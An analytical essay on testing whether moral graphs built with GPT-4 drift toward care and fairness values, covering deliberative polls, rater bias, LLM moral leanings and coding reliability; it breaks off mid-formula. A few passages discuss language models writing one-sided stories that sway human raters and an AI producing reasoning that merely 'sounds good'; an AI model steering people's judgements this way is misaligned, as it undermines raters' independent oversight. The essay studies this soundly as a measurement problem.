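The defenders have the stronger argument against Emler's boldest claim, that the test measures only politics, because politics alone doesn't easily explain why scores rise with moral education. But they haven't shown that a conservative with a low score reasons less well than a liberal with a high one, which is the comparison that matters for a moral graph.

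### Whether deliberation moves opinion in a liberal direction

Nobody fixes the order of the cards in a moral graph the way Kohlberg fixed the order of his stages. A closer precedent is the *deliberative poll*, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. A representative sample of people reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Participants answer the same survey before and after, so researchers can see how their views change.

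Such events have long attracted the suspicion that their organisers want a particular result. The American judge Richard Posner saw in them "a power grab by the articulate class". Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, realised that a bias of this kind should be visible across many events, whatever its cause. They collected 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly during polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses scored each statement on several value scales, for instance from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The researchers then checked whether support had grown more for statements at one end of each scale:

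| Value at the high end of the scale | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberalism | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism | 0.21 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 |
| Collectivism | 0.11 |

Opinion did not move on the liberal–conservative scale. The two largest correlations were with cosmopolitanism, whose opposite in this scheme is a national or parochial outlook, and egalitarianism, whose opposite is hierarchy. Opinion may therefore have shifted slightly away from something like loyalty and something like authority while looking neutral on the usual political scale. A test that coded a moral graph's cards as "liberal" or "conservative" could miss a drift for the same reason.

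The evidence for those two shifts is weak. Only cosmopolitanism passed the usual significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.04, which would double if the test counted shifts in both directions rather than only the predicted one. Gastil and colleagues report a p-value of 0.09 for collectivism, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements should give about 0.19, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. They also had no access to statements on which opinion had not changed, and with so few statements they could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. They offer the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

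Among just the 25 factual statements, such as whether free trade creates jobs, the correlation with cosmopolitanism rose to 0.43. The correlation with liberalism was 0.32 on factual statements and −0.26 on policy recommendations. Neither figure was statistically significant, but if both are real, they cancelled out in the full set. Opposite drifts in a moral graph could cancel out in the same way, for example if its abortion and homework scenarios drifted in different directions.

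A later and much larger analysis, *Deliberative Distortions*, came closer to testing Posner's suspicion. It covered 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue, from 21 deliberative polls. Groups did not routinely move toward the views of their socially advantaged members, and tended slightly to move away from them. This is good evidence that an articulate class does not dominate moderated discussions. It is less reassuring about a moral graph, whose raters judge alone, with no moderator or opponent to point out what a story leaves out.

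Neither analysis separates liberal from conservative participants, so neither can show who moved. Gastil and colleagues' procedure would still transfer well to a moral graph. Coders who don't know the direction of the edges would score the cards, and the researcher would check whether the edges tend to point toward one end of a scale. To test the critics' charge, the researcher would have to do this separately for each party's votes.

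### What raters may hear in the word "wiser"

To decide whether a fictional person became wiser, raters need some idea of what a wise person is like. The critics suggest that many raters picture an educated liberal who talks about feelings and autonomy, is curious about other points of view and doesn't rely on rules. The parent in the trial who gives up "Inspiring Discipline" for "Igniting Curiosity" fits this picture well.

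A liberal direction could be described as wisdom in two ways, which would produce different votes. In the first, raters might use their own side's picture of wisdom. Liberals would then see a gain in wisdom in stories that end in care or fairness. Conservatives, who endorse all five foundations more evenly on the questionnaires of Graham and colleagues, would see no consistent gain, or a loss when someone gives up loyalty or faith. This resembles the Defining Issues Test under its usual instructions, when people answer for themselves and liberals and conservatives score differently.

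Alternatively, raters of both parties might know which answer educated people expect, and give it. A conservative could think that the parent was right to insist on discipline and still guess that a psychologist would call the second value wiser. In Fisher and Sweeney's third experiment, conservatives had little trouble identifying the officially higher answers, which suggests that this is a real possibility. If so, agreement between liberals and conservatives on the direction of the arrows would show only that they share an idea of what sounds wise.

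A researcher could test whether raters sincerely endorse the values they call wiser by adding a question after each story, such as which of the two values they would want a close friend to live by. For example, conservative raters might call the individualizing card wiser in 65% of stories but choose it for a friend in only 40% (these figures are invented). They might have a good reason for the difference, but it would be hard to keep treating their votes as sincere endorsement. If the two figures were close, there would be much less reason to doubt their sincerity.

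In the standard form of the critics' case, raters use their own side's picture of wisdom. This predicts a clear drift among liberals and either no drift or a reversal among conservatives. A reversal would be the most telling result, because there is no good explanation for it under the shared-learning view. No drift among conservatives would be harder to interpret, since the simplest version of moral argument theory predicts that too. A clear drift among conservatives would be strong evidence against the standard form of the case, though they might have been voting for what they thought they were supposed to find wise.

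## The case that the procedure produces the drift

Raters act only at the last step of making a moral graph, after GPT-4 has interviewed the participants, written the cards, picked the pairs and drafted the stories. If GPT-4's output is biased toward care and fairness at any of these steps, the graph could drift that way even though no rater, liberal or conservative, prefers one direction to the other. Klingefjord and colleagues list model bias among the limitations of their method and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants.

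### How a slogan becomes a card

The search for a personal concern beneath each rule or slogan could put binding values at a disadvantage, because people often express them as rules that everyone should follow. In an example from Klingefjord and colleagues, the slogan "pro-choice" becomes a concern with encouraging the person to make their own choice, which is still about freedom. The rule that the person should follow the word of a religious leader becomes a concern with helping them find people who have more wisdom and life experience. This second change loses most of the authority, because it replaces a leader the person ought to obey with a mentor who offers perspective.

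The Meaning Alignment Institute planned similar treatment for what it called "bad values" in its original design for the method. A participant who began with white supremacy might end with "protecting my community". That is still a loyalty value, so the treatment doesn't always remove the binding content. The institute also wanted the model's wording to help people of different ideologies embrace the same card. That makes sense in a method meant to find common ground, but the wording that offends nobody may often be the wording of care and fairness.

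The one complete interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published is not a very good fit for the suspicion that the procedure produces the drift. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card began by writing that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain. The finished card omits the pain, which is a concern of care, so it is closer to the binding values than the participant's first message was. The participant also said that in college they would have had an abortion because they were "more concerned about myself", but that they stopped being pro-choice as their faith matured. That is roughly a move from autonomy to religious duty. The interviewer summarised it as valuing "the process of maturation and reflection", which leaves out the view the participant reached.

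Participants seemed content. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, which describes the interviewing chatbot, says the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". This offers some reassurance, but not much, because the chatbot is checking its own work and people can recognise themselves in a card that omits half of what they first said.

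A lean at this stage could also hide a drift. The drift count covers only arrows between finished cards, so it misses the change when an interview turns a loyalty slogan into a care card. The graph also then has one fewer binding card for arrows to leave. A graph could therefore have a drift count of zero even though the interviews had moved many participants far from their opening words.

### Proposals and acceptances

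GPT-4 also determines which of two values comes second in a story. Under the Meaning Alignment Institute's design, participants compare their value with another only if the software finds one that might be more comprehensive. The arrows in the finished graph therefore depend on both the stories GPT-4 generates and the ones raters accept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes 20 stories that run from a binding card to an individualizing one and 5 that run the other way. Raters accept 80% of each kind. The graph then has 16 edges toward individualizing values and 4 away from them, a drift count of 12, although the raters favoured neither direction. In general:

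edges toward / edges away = (stories toward / stories away) × (acceptance rate toward / acceptance rate away)

The first ratio on the right belongs to the model and the second to the raters. In the example they are 4 and 1, so the model accounts for the whole drift. Two more invented cases show how badly the drift count can mislead:

| | Stories toward / away | Accepted toward / away | Edges toward / away | Drift count |
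|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters favour neither direction | 20 / 5 | 80% / 80% | 16 / 4 | 12 |
| Raters favour binding values | 20 / 5 | 60% / 100% | 12 / 5 | 7 |
| Raters favour individualizing values | 10 / 10 | 80% / 50% | 8 / 5 | 3 |

The last graph has the smallest drift count, and it's the only one in which the raters themselves leaned toward care and fairness.

Separating the two ratios requires a record of every candidate pair, including those that never became edges. In the trial, disagreement about direction eliminated only two pairs. The model may have proposed the right directions, or raters may approve of nearly any direction they are shown, in which case the graph mostly reproduces the model's proposals.

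Equal acceptance rates would not refute the shared-learning view. GPT-4 may propose more moves toward care because more of those moves are real gains, and raters may accept most proposals in every direction because they can tell that most are improvements. But then the evidence for the direction would come from GPT-4's choice of proposals. The moral graph is supposed to record the judgement of 500 Americans, and nobody can know what those Americans think of moves in the opposite direction until they have been shown stories with such moves.

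### What the story adds

The published story about discipline and curiosity shows how much a story can contribute, because it describes a drawback of discipline but none of curiosity. Its narrator used to stick to routines and felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, with no discipline needed. The "Inspiring Discipline" card lists examples, role models, strategies and a sense of achievement, but doesn't mention exhaustion.

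A story in the other direction is easy to invent. A student follows her curiosity from astronomy to Arabic to the cello and finishes nothing. She then takes up a strict practice routine and discovers that discipline turns an interest into a skill. A rater who read only this version might well have accepted it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute described this danger in a different setting. It hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add edges to the graph for humans to check, but wrote that this would work only if the AI could not produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. GPT-4 may already produce such reasoning well enough to convince a rater who spends a minute or two on each story.

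Raters may also lean toward "yes" regardless of the story. Yilmaz and Saribay (2017) discuss this problem with the standard moral foundations questionnaire in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*. People find agreeing with a statement easier than rejecting it, especially when they don't think much about it, and the questionnaire has no reversed items to catch those who agree with everything. Such people score high on all five foundations and so look very conservative. In a moral graph, the same habit supports whichever direction the model proposed.

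If 40% of raters accept any story and the other 60% judge it carefully but split evenly, 70% of all raters accept the story. The arrow then has a comfortable majority even though the careful raters, as a group, didn't favor it.

### Experiments on abstract and analytic thinking

How the interviewer phrases its question may also matter. The Meaning Alignment Institute says people agree much more when asked the "slightly more abstract question" of what a chatbot should take into account, rather than how it should respond. If abstract thinking favours care and fairness, some of that agreement would come from the question.

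Napier and Luguri reported such an effect in 2013. According to *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* (Dolan, 2014), participants did a task that put them in either an abstract or a concrete frame of mind, then answered a short moral foundations questionnaire. The abstract group endorsed individualizing values more and binding values less than the concrete group. Liberals and conservatives shifted by the same amount. Napier and Luguri concluded that justice and welfare make up the "gist" of morality, while loyalty, authority and purity matter more in some situations than in others.

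The finding did not replicate in either of the two preregistered studies reported in *Does an Abstract Mind-Set Increase the Internal Consistency of Moral Attitudes*, which had 694 American and Turkish participants in total. The experiment was based on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially remote or unlikely. That theory has also replicated poorly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), tested it with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55. In the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference on improving psychological science, researchers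 repeated 20 randomly chosen studies and 19 failed to replicate.

These large projects don't directly test whether abstract thinking leads people to favour care. Abstract thinking could have that effect even if distance doesn't make people think abstractly. The two preregistered studies did test for the effect, and their results give little reason to suspect that the institute's abstract question causes the drift.

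The evidence on careful thinking is somewhat better. In their first experiment, Yilmaz and Saribay gave 396 people in Turkey three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Half the participants did the puzzles before the moral foundations questionnaire and half did them afterwards. In a second experiment, 52 of 103 students received ten minutes of training in how to solve such problems. The average scores were:

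| | Individualizing | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles after the questionnaire | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Puzzles before the questionnaire | 3.94 | 3.31 |
| No training | 4.46 | 3.13 |
| Training | 4.78 | 3.19 |

Individualizing scores rose by a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and half a standard deviation in the second, while binding scores, which the researchers had expected to fall, barely changed. Political orientation made no detectable difference to the effect, although 103 students are too few to rule one out. A tendency to agree with everything can't easily explain the rise, because careful thinking should weaken that tendency.

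In *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*, Wright and Baril (2011) distracted people or tired them out before measuring their values, and conservatives then gave less weight to the binding foundations. If conservatives need mental effort to uphold loyalty, authority and purity, an interview that makes them reflect should instead strengthen those values and work against a drift. But Yilmaz and Saribay note that two later studies failed to replicate this result. In another experiment they cite, distraction raised the value people placed on care and authority, two foundations with little in common. They suspect people were agreeing by default, since distraction makes it harder to disagree.

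Reflection does not seem to push people toward care under every framing. Thinking in terms of costs and markets made individualizing values seem less important to moderates and conservatives, but not to liberals, according to *Market Mindset Reduces Endorsement of Individualizing Moral Foundations, but Not in Liberals*. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports that people who gave reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

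The remaining evidence is a modest effect of analytic thinking, found in two experiments by one team, and either side could cite it. Yilmaz and Saribay think it supports the view that care and fairness are the essence of morality, in which case it would be a small instance of learning. A sceptic would reply that a few minutes of logic puzzles can't teach anyone much about loyalty. Liberals and conservatives appeared to respond alike, which matters for a test of drift. If the procedure affected both groups equally, both would drift, so agreement between them can't by itself show that they have learned anything.

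### Which foundations language models favour

There is firmer evidence that the model writing the cards and stories leans toward care and fairness. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings.

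At almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American sample than smaller and earlier ones. A moral graph made with a newer model might therefore start with a stronger lean than the 2023 trial did. This is an extrapolation, because the most recent models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025.

Kirgis offers an innocent explanation for some of the gap. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train their models to be honest, so a model could judge disloyalty mildly without giving less weight to groups. The models also ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as people did, so the differences are of degree.

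In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank the five foundations, and all of them put care first and fairness second. The ranking alone proves little, since most people also put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. But fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, generally increased the liberal lean. Developers' choices therefore seem to affect the lean, and different models could tilt a moral graph by different amounts.

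Neuman and colleagues object to calling this a bias. They compare the models' outlook to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. A model has no family, nation or church, so it might be unusually impartial. But impartiality is a questionable qualification for judging loyalty, which depends on particular attachments. Kohlberg's critics objected to a similar assumption in his work, that the impartial view is the more mature one.

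Rating scenes and ranking foundations both differ from writing a story about moral growth. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) includes a closer task, in which the model gives advice on dilemmas that each involve one foundation. Its score is the share of cases in which the advice follows that foundation. A researcher could get closer by giving the model equal numbers of binding and individualizing cards and counting how often it puts the individualizing card second. For an existing graph, the researcher could get that count directly from the list of candidate pairs.

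### Separating the model's choices from the raters' judgements

The most useful remedy is to write every story in both directions. One randomly chosen group of raters reads about a person who moves from discipline to curiosity, and another group reads about a person who moves from curiosity to discipline. The researcher then compares the two acceptance rates.

Yes-saying adds equally to both acceptance rates. Suppose again that 40% of raters accept anything. Half of the careful 60% accept the story that ends in the individualizing card, and a quarter accept its reverse. The overall acceptance rates are then 70% and 55%. The 15-point gap can't come from yes-saying, although it understates the 25-point gap among careful raters. Each story is also accepted by a majority, even though the method's own definition doesn't allow two values to each be wiser than the other in the same context. One-way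 stories would conceal this contradiction.

The trial's data may already contain some reversed stories. The Meaning Alignment Institute called the two pairs it dropped "bidirectional edges", which could mean that stories went in both directions or only that the votes were split.

Reversing every story doubles the number of judgements needed. Tossing a coin to set the direction of each story before the model writes it avoids the extra judgements. The model then no longer determines which value comes second, and the proposals should be roughly balanced over many pairs.

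Neither remedy guarantees stories of equal quality. A model that leans toward care may write a moving story about becoming more compassionate and a dull one about becoming more loyal. The researcher should have several writers produce stories for the same pairs. Kirgis found that models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American sample than the most capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they would be a useful comparison. Human writers from both parties would be better still. If raters favour the individualizing card no matter who writes the story, the writing is unlikely to be the cause.

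Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants could apply the narrow sense of "wiser" when they had a story to judge. Raters who saw only the two cards might just pick the value they like, so the stories are worth keeping even if dropping them might be simpler. A small group who saw only the cards would still be a useful comparison.

Both reversal and random direction leave the choice of pairs to the model. The model could pair a crude card about obedience with a thoughtful one about care, and the care card would deserve to win in either direction. To prevent this, the researcher could draw pairs at random from the binding and individualizing cards in the same context. But ten binding cards and twenty individualizing ones make 200 possible pairs, and many would be wasted because the two cards would have too little in common for either to improve on the other.

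Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. The participant who stopped being pro-choice had supplied one, which described a move toward a binding value. A collection of such stories would show which way values had actually moved among people willing to talk about it. Collecting them would still require an interviewer who didn't obscure the direction of the change.

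A researcher can test whether the interviewer causes drift by comparing each participant's first message with the finished card. Labelers who see either the messages or the cards, but not both, would classify each text as binding, individualizing or neither. Suppose 40 participants open with a binding message and 12 of them end with an individualizing card, while 60 open with an individualizing message and 3 of them end with a binding card. The interviews would then have moved 30% of the first group from binding to individualizing and 5% of the second group in the opposite direction.

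The interviewer's defenders could say it found what those 12 people really cared about. To help settle this, the researcher can show each participant two cards in random order, one that stays close to their opening words and one from the full interview, and ask which describes them better. If most of the 12 chose the card closer to their opening words, the interviewer would have replaced their values rather than uncovered them.

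## Coding each value by moral foundation

The labels on the cards determine which arrows enter the drift count. If a researcher labels "Igniting Curiosity" as care, the arrow into it from "Inspiring Discipline" can add one to the count, but if the researcher gives it no foundation, that arrow isn't counted. The trial's graph has only 100 arrows, so a handful of such decisions could create or hide a drift. Researchers should therefore settle the coding rules before anyone looks at which way the arrows point.

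### What coders read and how they label it

Coders should read the finished card rather than the interview behind it, because raters voted on the card. For example, the participant behind "Religious Adherence" wanted it applied only to fellow Christians, but raters never saw that condition. Raters did see the upgrade stories, so a second group of coders could label those to check whether GPT-4 added a foundation that neither card contains.

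*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) provides a coding guide that needs little adaptation. Its coders labelled 16,123 Reddit comments, first marking every foundation a comment expressed. If they found none, they checked for "thin" morality, which means calling something good or wrong without indicating why. If they didn't find that either, they marked the comment as non-moral. Finally, they recorded how confident they were.

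Coders likewise need to be able to give a values card several labels, since many cards combine concerns. They also need a "none of these" code for thin morality and non-moral content. Without it, they have to force a card about curiosity into the nearest foundation, which will often be care. A separate code for liberty would also be useful, since some researchers treat it as a further foundation. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* lists it among the proposed additions, along with honour and ownership.

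The researcher then needs a rule for turning several labels into one. A simple option is to count a card as binding if it has at least one binding label and no individualizing ones, and as individualizing if it has at least one individualizing label and no binding ones. The researcher leaves out cards with both kinds of label or neither.

Coders should see the cards in random order, without the arrows, votes or rankings. Someone who knows that a card won may look for something kind in it. Coders also shouldn't know the writer's politics. Trager and colleagues give the example of a comment that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". A coder who thinks the writer supports civil rights might choose equality, while one who thinks the writer is a conservative Christian might choose purity. If coders label cards according to the writer's party, any comparison between the parties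 will partly reflect the coders' stereotypes.

The coders should come from both political sides, for instance three liberals and three conservatives. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept five, chosen partly for how well they agreed with the others. The final group leaned liberal. Choosing coders for agreement is risky when most of the pool shares a political outlook, because it can remove people who would have read the texts differently.

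Six coders judging 85 cards each make 510 judgements in total, which is a few days' work. There is little reason to automate the coding for a graph of this size.

### Two difficult cases from the trial

The coding of "Religious Adherence" may depend on whether coders consider the user's side or the chatbot's. Its list covers feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit a person's religion, and the consequences of departing from it. Most coders would probably tick purity, which includes the sacred, and some would add loyalty or authority. But Klingefjord and colleagues phrase their cards as instructions to ChatGPT, and this one is to help users follow their own religious beliefs, whatever those are. For the chatbot, that could be respect for personal choice.

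Coding is difficult because a text can mention a value without endorsing it. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German conservative who told parliament that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets". The word "fair" reflects the Greens' values, not the speaker's. For a moral graph, coders should label the value of the person who lives by the card, since raters judge that person's wisdom. Under this rule, coders would label "Religious Adherence" as binding.

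"Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning card in the same branch, is harder. The emphasis on faith suggests purity and the emphasis on personal conscience suggests liberty, but neither is clearly about care or fairness. If an arrow ran directly from "Religious Adherence" to this card, its effect would depend on how the researcher treats liberty:

- If liberty doesn't count, both cards are binding and the arrow adds nothing to D.
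- If liberty counts as individualizing, as it does in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, the winning card is mixed. The simple rule drops it, so the arrow again adds nothing.
- If the researcher gives mixed cards a partial score, the arrow counts as half a step toward the individualizing side.

One such partial score is:

score = (individualizing labels − binding labels) / (individualizing labels + binding labels)

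"Religious Adherence" scores −1, "Faith-anchored personal growth" scores 0, and a pure care card scores +1. The score of 0 reflects a real change, from following religious principles to consulting one's own conscience, but not a move toward care or fairness. I would leave liberty out of the main count, to match the definition of drift used here, and report a second count that includes it.

A coder could assign "Inspiring Discipline" to authority because someone is instilling discipline in someone else. But the card also mentions achievement, which could suggest a concern with effort and reward. That concern would fall under fairness in the older questionnaires, making the card individualizing.

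"Igniting Curiosity" is about noticing when a person's eyes light up and guiding them toward their passions. "None of these" seems the best code, but Trager and colleagues include nurturing among the virtues of care, so a generous coder might code encouraging a child's interests as care. Of the four ways to combine these readings, only authority followed by care adds to the drift count.

If an arrow's first value is best coded as authority and its second as "none of these", the arrow leaves the binding values without reaching the individualizing ones. A graph could contain many such arrows and still have a drift count of zero. The researcher should count them separately, along with arrows that run from "none of these" back to a binding value. People might agree that a particular value improves on obedience without agreeing that care or fairness does.

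### Why fairness is hard to place

In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised moral foundations questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into *equality*, a concern for equal treatment and outcomes, and *proportionality*, a concern that people get what they deserve for their effort, talent or contribution. The equality items include the statement that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and the proportionality items include the statement that the size of a worker's raise should reflect their effort.

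Someone can easily agree with equality and reject proportionality, or the reverse. Equality generally appeals more to liberals, and proportionality tends to appeal at least as much to conservatives. Arrows from loyalty to equality and from loyalty to merit therefore have different political meanings, though both would count as moves toward fairness under the original five foundations.

Fairness scored as a single foundation already has a clear political lean. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reports that fairness had a correlation of −0.30 with conservatism on the standard questionnaire and −0.47 on a task that made people trade foundations off against each other. The correlation for care was −0.24 on both measures. Raters of upgrade stories also compare values, so their fairness scores may have a correlation closer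 to −0.47. Neither fairness correlation shows how much of the lean comes from equality.

The following invented edge counts show how much the split could matter:

| Edges between | Running toward the second | Running toward the first |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and care | 8 | 5 |
| Binding and equality | 4 | 3 |
| Binding and proportionality | 9 | 1 |
| Proportionality and care or equality | 2 | 6 |

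If the researcher codes both halves of fairness as individualizing, 21 edges run toward the individualizing side and 9 run away, so D is 12. If they leave out proportionality cards, the split is 12 to 8 and D is 4. If they group proportionality with the binding values because conservatives favour it, the split is 14 to 14 and D is 0.

Grouping merit with the binding values is hard to defend, because rewarding people by merit doesn't obviously bind a group together. But this coding shows that people in this graph mostly prefer merit to loyalty and authority, and also prefer it to care and equality. It would be misleading to call that a drift toward liberal values.

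The researcher should code equality and proportionality, the two halves of fairness, separately and state in advance which count is the main one. I would include both in the main count, because the claim under test is about care and fairness as moral psychologists have usually defined them, and report a second count that leaves out proportionality. If the two counts differ greatly, the conclusion should be about equality or proportionality rather than fairness.

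### How well coders need to agree

Coders can agree often by chance, especially about a rare foundation. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It works with any number of coders, even if some skip cards.

If two coders each mark five of the 85 cards as purity, but only two of those cards are the same, they disagree on six cards. The observed disagreement is then 6/85, or 0.0706. Of their 170 answers, 10 are "yes" and 160 are "no", so two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 10 × 160 / (170 × 169), or 0.1114. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0706/0.1114, or 0.37, which is poor, though the coders agreed on 93% of the cards.

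Some researchers prefer a statistic called PABAK, which adjusts for rare labels differently. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, it is twice the proportion of agreement minus 1. Here it would be 0.86, which looks excellent. Trager and colleagues found the same contrast in their Reddit data, with mostly low values on a chance-corrected measure and medium to high values of PABAK. They prefer PABAK because moral language is rare. But a high PABAK may mean only that coders agree about the many texts in which a foundation is absent. In the Reddit data, most coders found purity in just 323 comments, or 2% of the total. A researcher testing for drift needs to know whether coders agree on which cards are about purity, so alpha for each foundation is more informative.

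When coders may choose several labels, the calculation must also handle partial agreement. A common choice is the *Jaccard distance*, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number of distinct labels either chose, then subtracts the result from 1. If one coder chooses purity and another chooses purity and authority, they share one label out of two, so the distance is 0.5.

With this measure, Rehbein and colleagues report an alpha of 0.56 for four trained coders who labelled moral passages in German party manifestos. All four chose the same label for about half the passages, and at least three did so for 80%. Rehbein and colleagues consider this substantial agreement, but I would be more cautious, because Krippendorff suggested a minimum of about 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Values cards might be easier to code, since each one is supposed to describe a single value,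 but the two examples from the trial give me little confidence that they are.

### Whether liberals and conservatives code alike

The drift count would depend on the coders' politics if liberals and conservatives disagreed about which foundations a card expresses. The best evidence that they mostly agree comes from *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova et al., 2021), in which 568 Americans (53% liberal, 47% conservative) matched arguments to both possible answers on moral questions from a pool of 98.

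The researchers then calculated how often each group linked each kind of argument to each opinion, and compared the groups with a *concordance coefficient*, which is 1 if their figures match exactly. Liberals and conservatives scored 0.93. Because the samples were limited, even two groups with identical views would have scored about 0.94. Left-wing and right-wing participants in Britain scored 0.86, compared with about 0.87 for identical views.

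When the researchers divided Americans by their answer to each question, agreement between people on opposite sides was also high, at 0.82 compared with 0.85 for perfect agreement. So someone who opposes an opinion can usually still recognise the reasons for it.

This suggests that the coders' politics will matter less than one might fear, but a mixed team is still necessary. These figures are averages over dozens of people for each question, while a moral graph may have only six coders, so individual errors would be less likely to cancel out. (Rehbein and colleagues saw something similar. Two human coders' overall scores correlated at 0.79 or more for each foundation they found, even though the four coders often did not all agree on a given passage.) Participants also chose from a list of ready-made arguments, which is easier than spotting a foundation in a card that doesn't name it.

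The researcher can easily check whether the coders' politics affect the result by calculating D once with the liberal coders' labels and once with the conservative coders' labels. If the two counts are close, the coders' politics can't explain much of the result.

### Dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models

If a larger moral graph had thousands of cards, a researcher might want software to code them. The simplest method is to count the words that a dictionary associates with each foundation. Rehbein and colleagues compared several such dictionaries with their trained coders, and none matched the coders on every foundation. The best one, an English dictionary applied to translated manifestos, matched them on care, fairness and loyalty but not on authority. Only about a fifth of the moral passages named an abstract value such as freedom, while the rest described actions and goals,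 often in ordinary language.

Dictionaries may also detect some foundations less reliably than others. The coding guide by Trager and colleagues describes an earlier study that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to the moral foundations questionnaire. People who cared more about care, fairness or purity used more words from the matching list, but those who cared more about loyalty or authority did not. A dictionary could therefore miss two of the three binding foundations more often than the individualizing ones.

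A *trained classifier* is a smaller language model that researchers have adjusted on thousands of hand-labelled texts. Trager and colleagues measured its accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Their best classifier scored 0.62 for care, 0.58 for equality, 0.51 for purity, 0.45 for loyalty, 0.40 for authority and 0.37 for proportionality. When they trained it on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets, it scored 0.53 for care and 0.28 for purity. Values cards differ from both kinds of text, so the researcher would have to label many cards by hand to train a classifier on them.

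General-purpose language models need no such training, but the evidence on them looks contradictory. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, concluded that these models miss a great deal of moral content and do worse than trained classifiers. A month later, in *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), the same two researchers concluded that the best models usually rank among the top quarter of human coders. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, on the same collection of tweets:

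| | Missed, first study | Missed, second study | Wrongly added, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 36% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 26% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 19% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 25% |
| Purity | 65% | 8% | 12% |

The studies differ mainly in what the researchers counted as the right answer. In the first, a tweet counted as expressing loyalty if even one human coder thought it did. In the second, a statistical model estimated the right answer from all the coders' labels and how reliable each coder seemed to be. If only one coder saw loyalty in a tweet, a model being tested that doesn't label it as loyalty makes an error by the first standard but not necessarily by the second.

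Neither standard is obviously correct, but in both studies the model's errors make the texts look more focused on care and fairness than they are, which is a problem for a drift test. By the first standard, the model missed most of the loyalty, authority and purity that any coder saw, but much less of the care and fairness. By the second, it found most of the loyalty, authority and purity, but it also labeled more than a third of the tweets that didn't express care as expressing it.

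OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, another model in the second study, had a similar weakness. On news passages, its balanced accuracy was 78% for care and 77% for fairness, but only 62% to 66% for the binding foundations. (Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on texts that express a foundation and its accuracy on texts that don't, so guessing gives 50%.) DeepSeek-V3, however, did better on loyalty than on fairness in the same passages.

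Assigning too many foundations is also a problem. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned all five to a comment about a therapist who had betrayed a confidence. It included purity because, by its reading, the comment treated confidentiality as sacred. No human coder had found any moral language in the comment. An independent expert agreed with the models' labels in most of the disputed cases, so human coders do seem to miss some moral language. But a card with all five labels can't be classed as either binding or individualizing, and a coder that labels this freely would leave few edges to count.

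These models date from 2025, and current ones may well be better. A researcher using one should test it on a few hundred hand-coded cards and report how often it misses each foundation and how often it assigns each one wrongly. The model should also come from a different developer than the one that wrote the cards. Even then, both models could be biased toward care, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the coding is correct.

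### What coding errors do to the drift count

Random errors make a drift look smaller. This can be shown using only the cards that are truly binding or individualizing, with x equal to 1 for an individualizing card and 0 for a binding one. Each edge adds the x of the card it points to minus the x of the card it leaves, which is +1 for a move from a binding card to an individualizing one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if both cards are of the same kind.

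If a coder flips each label with probability e, the expected label is:

(1 − e) × x + e × (1 − x) = e + (1 − 2e) × x

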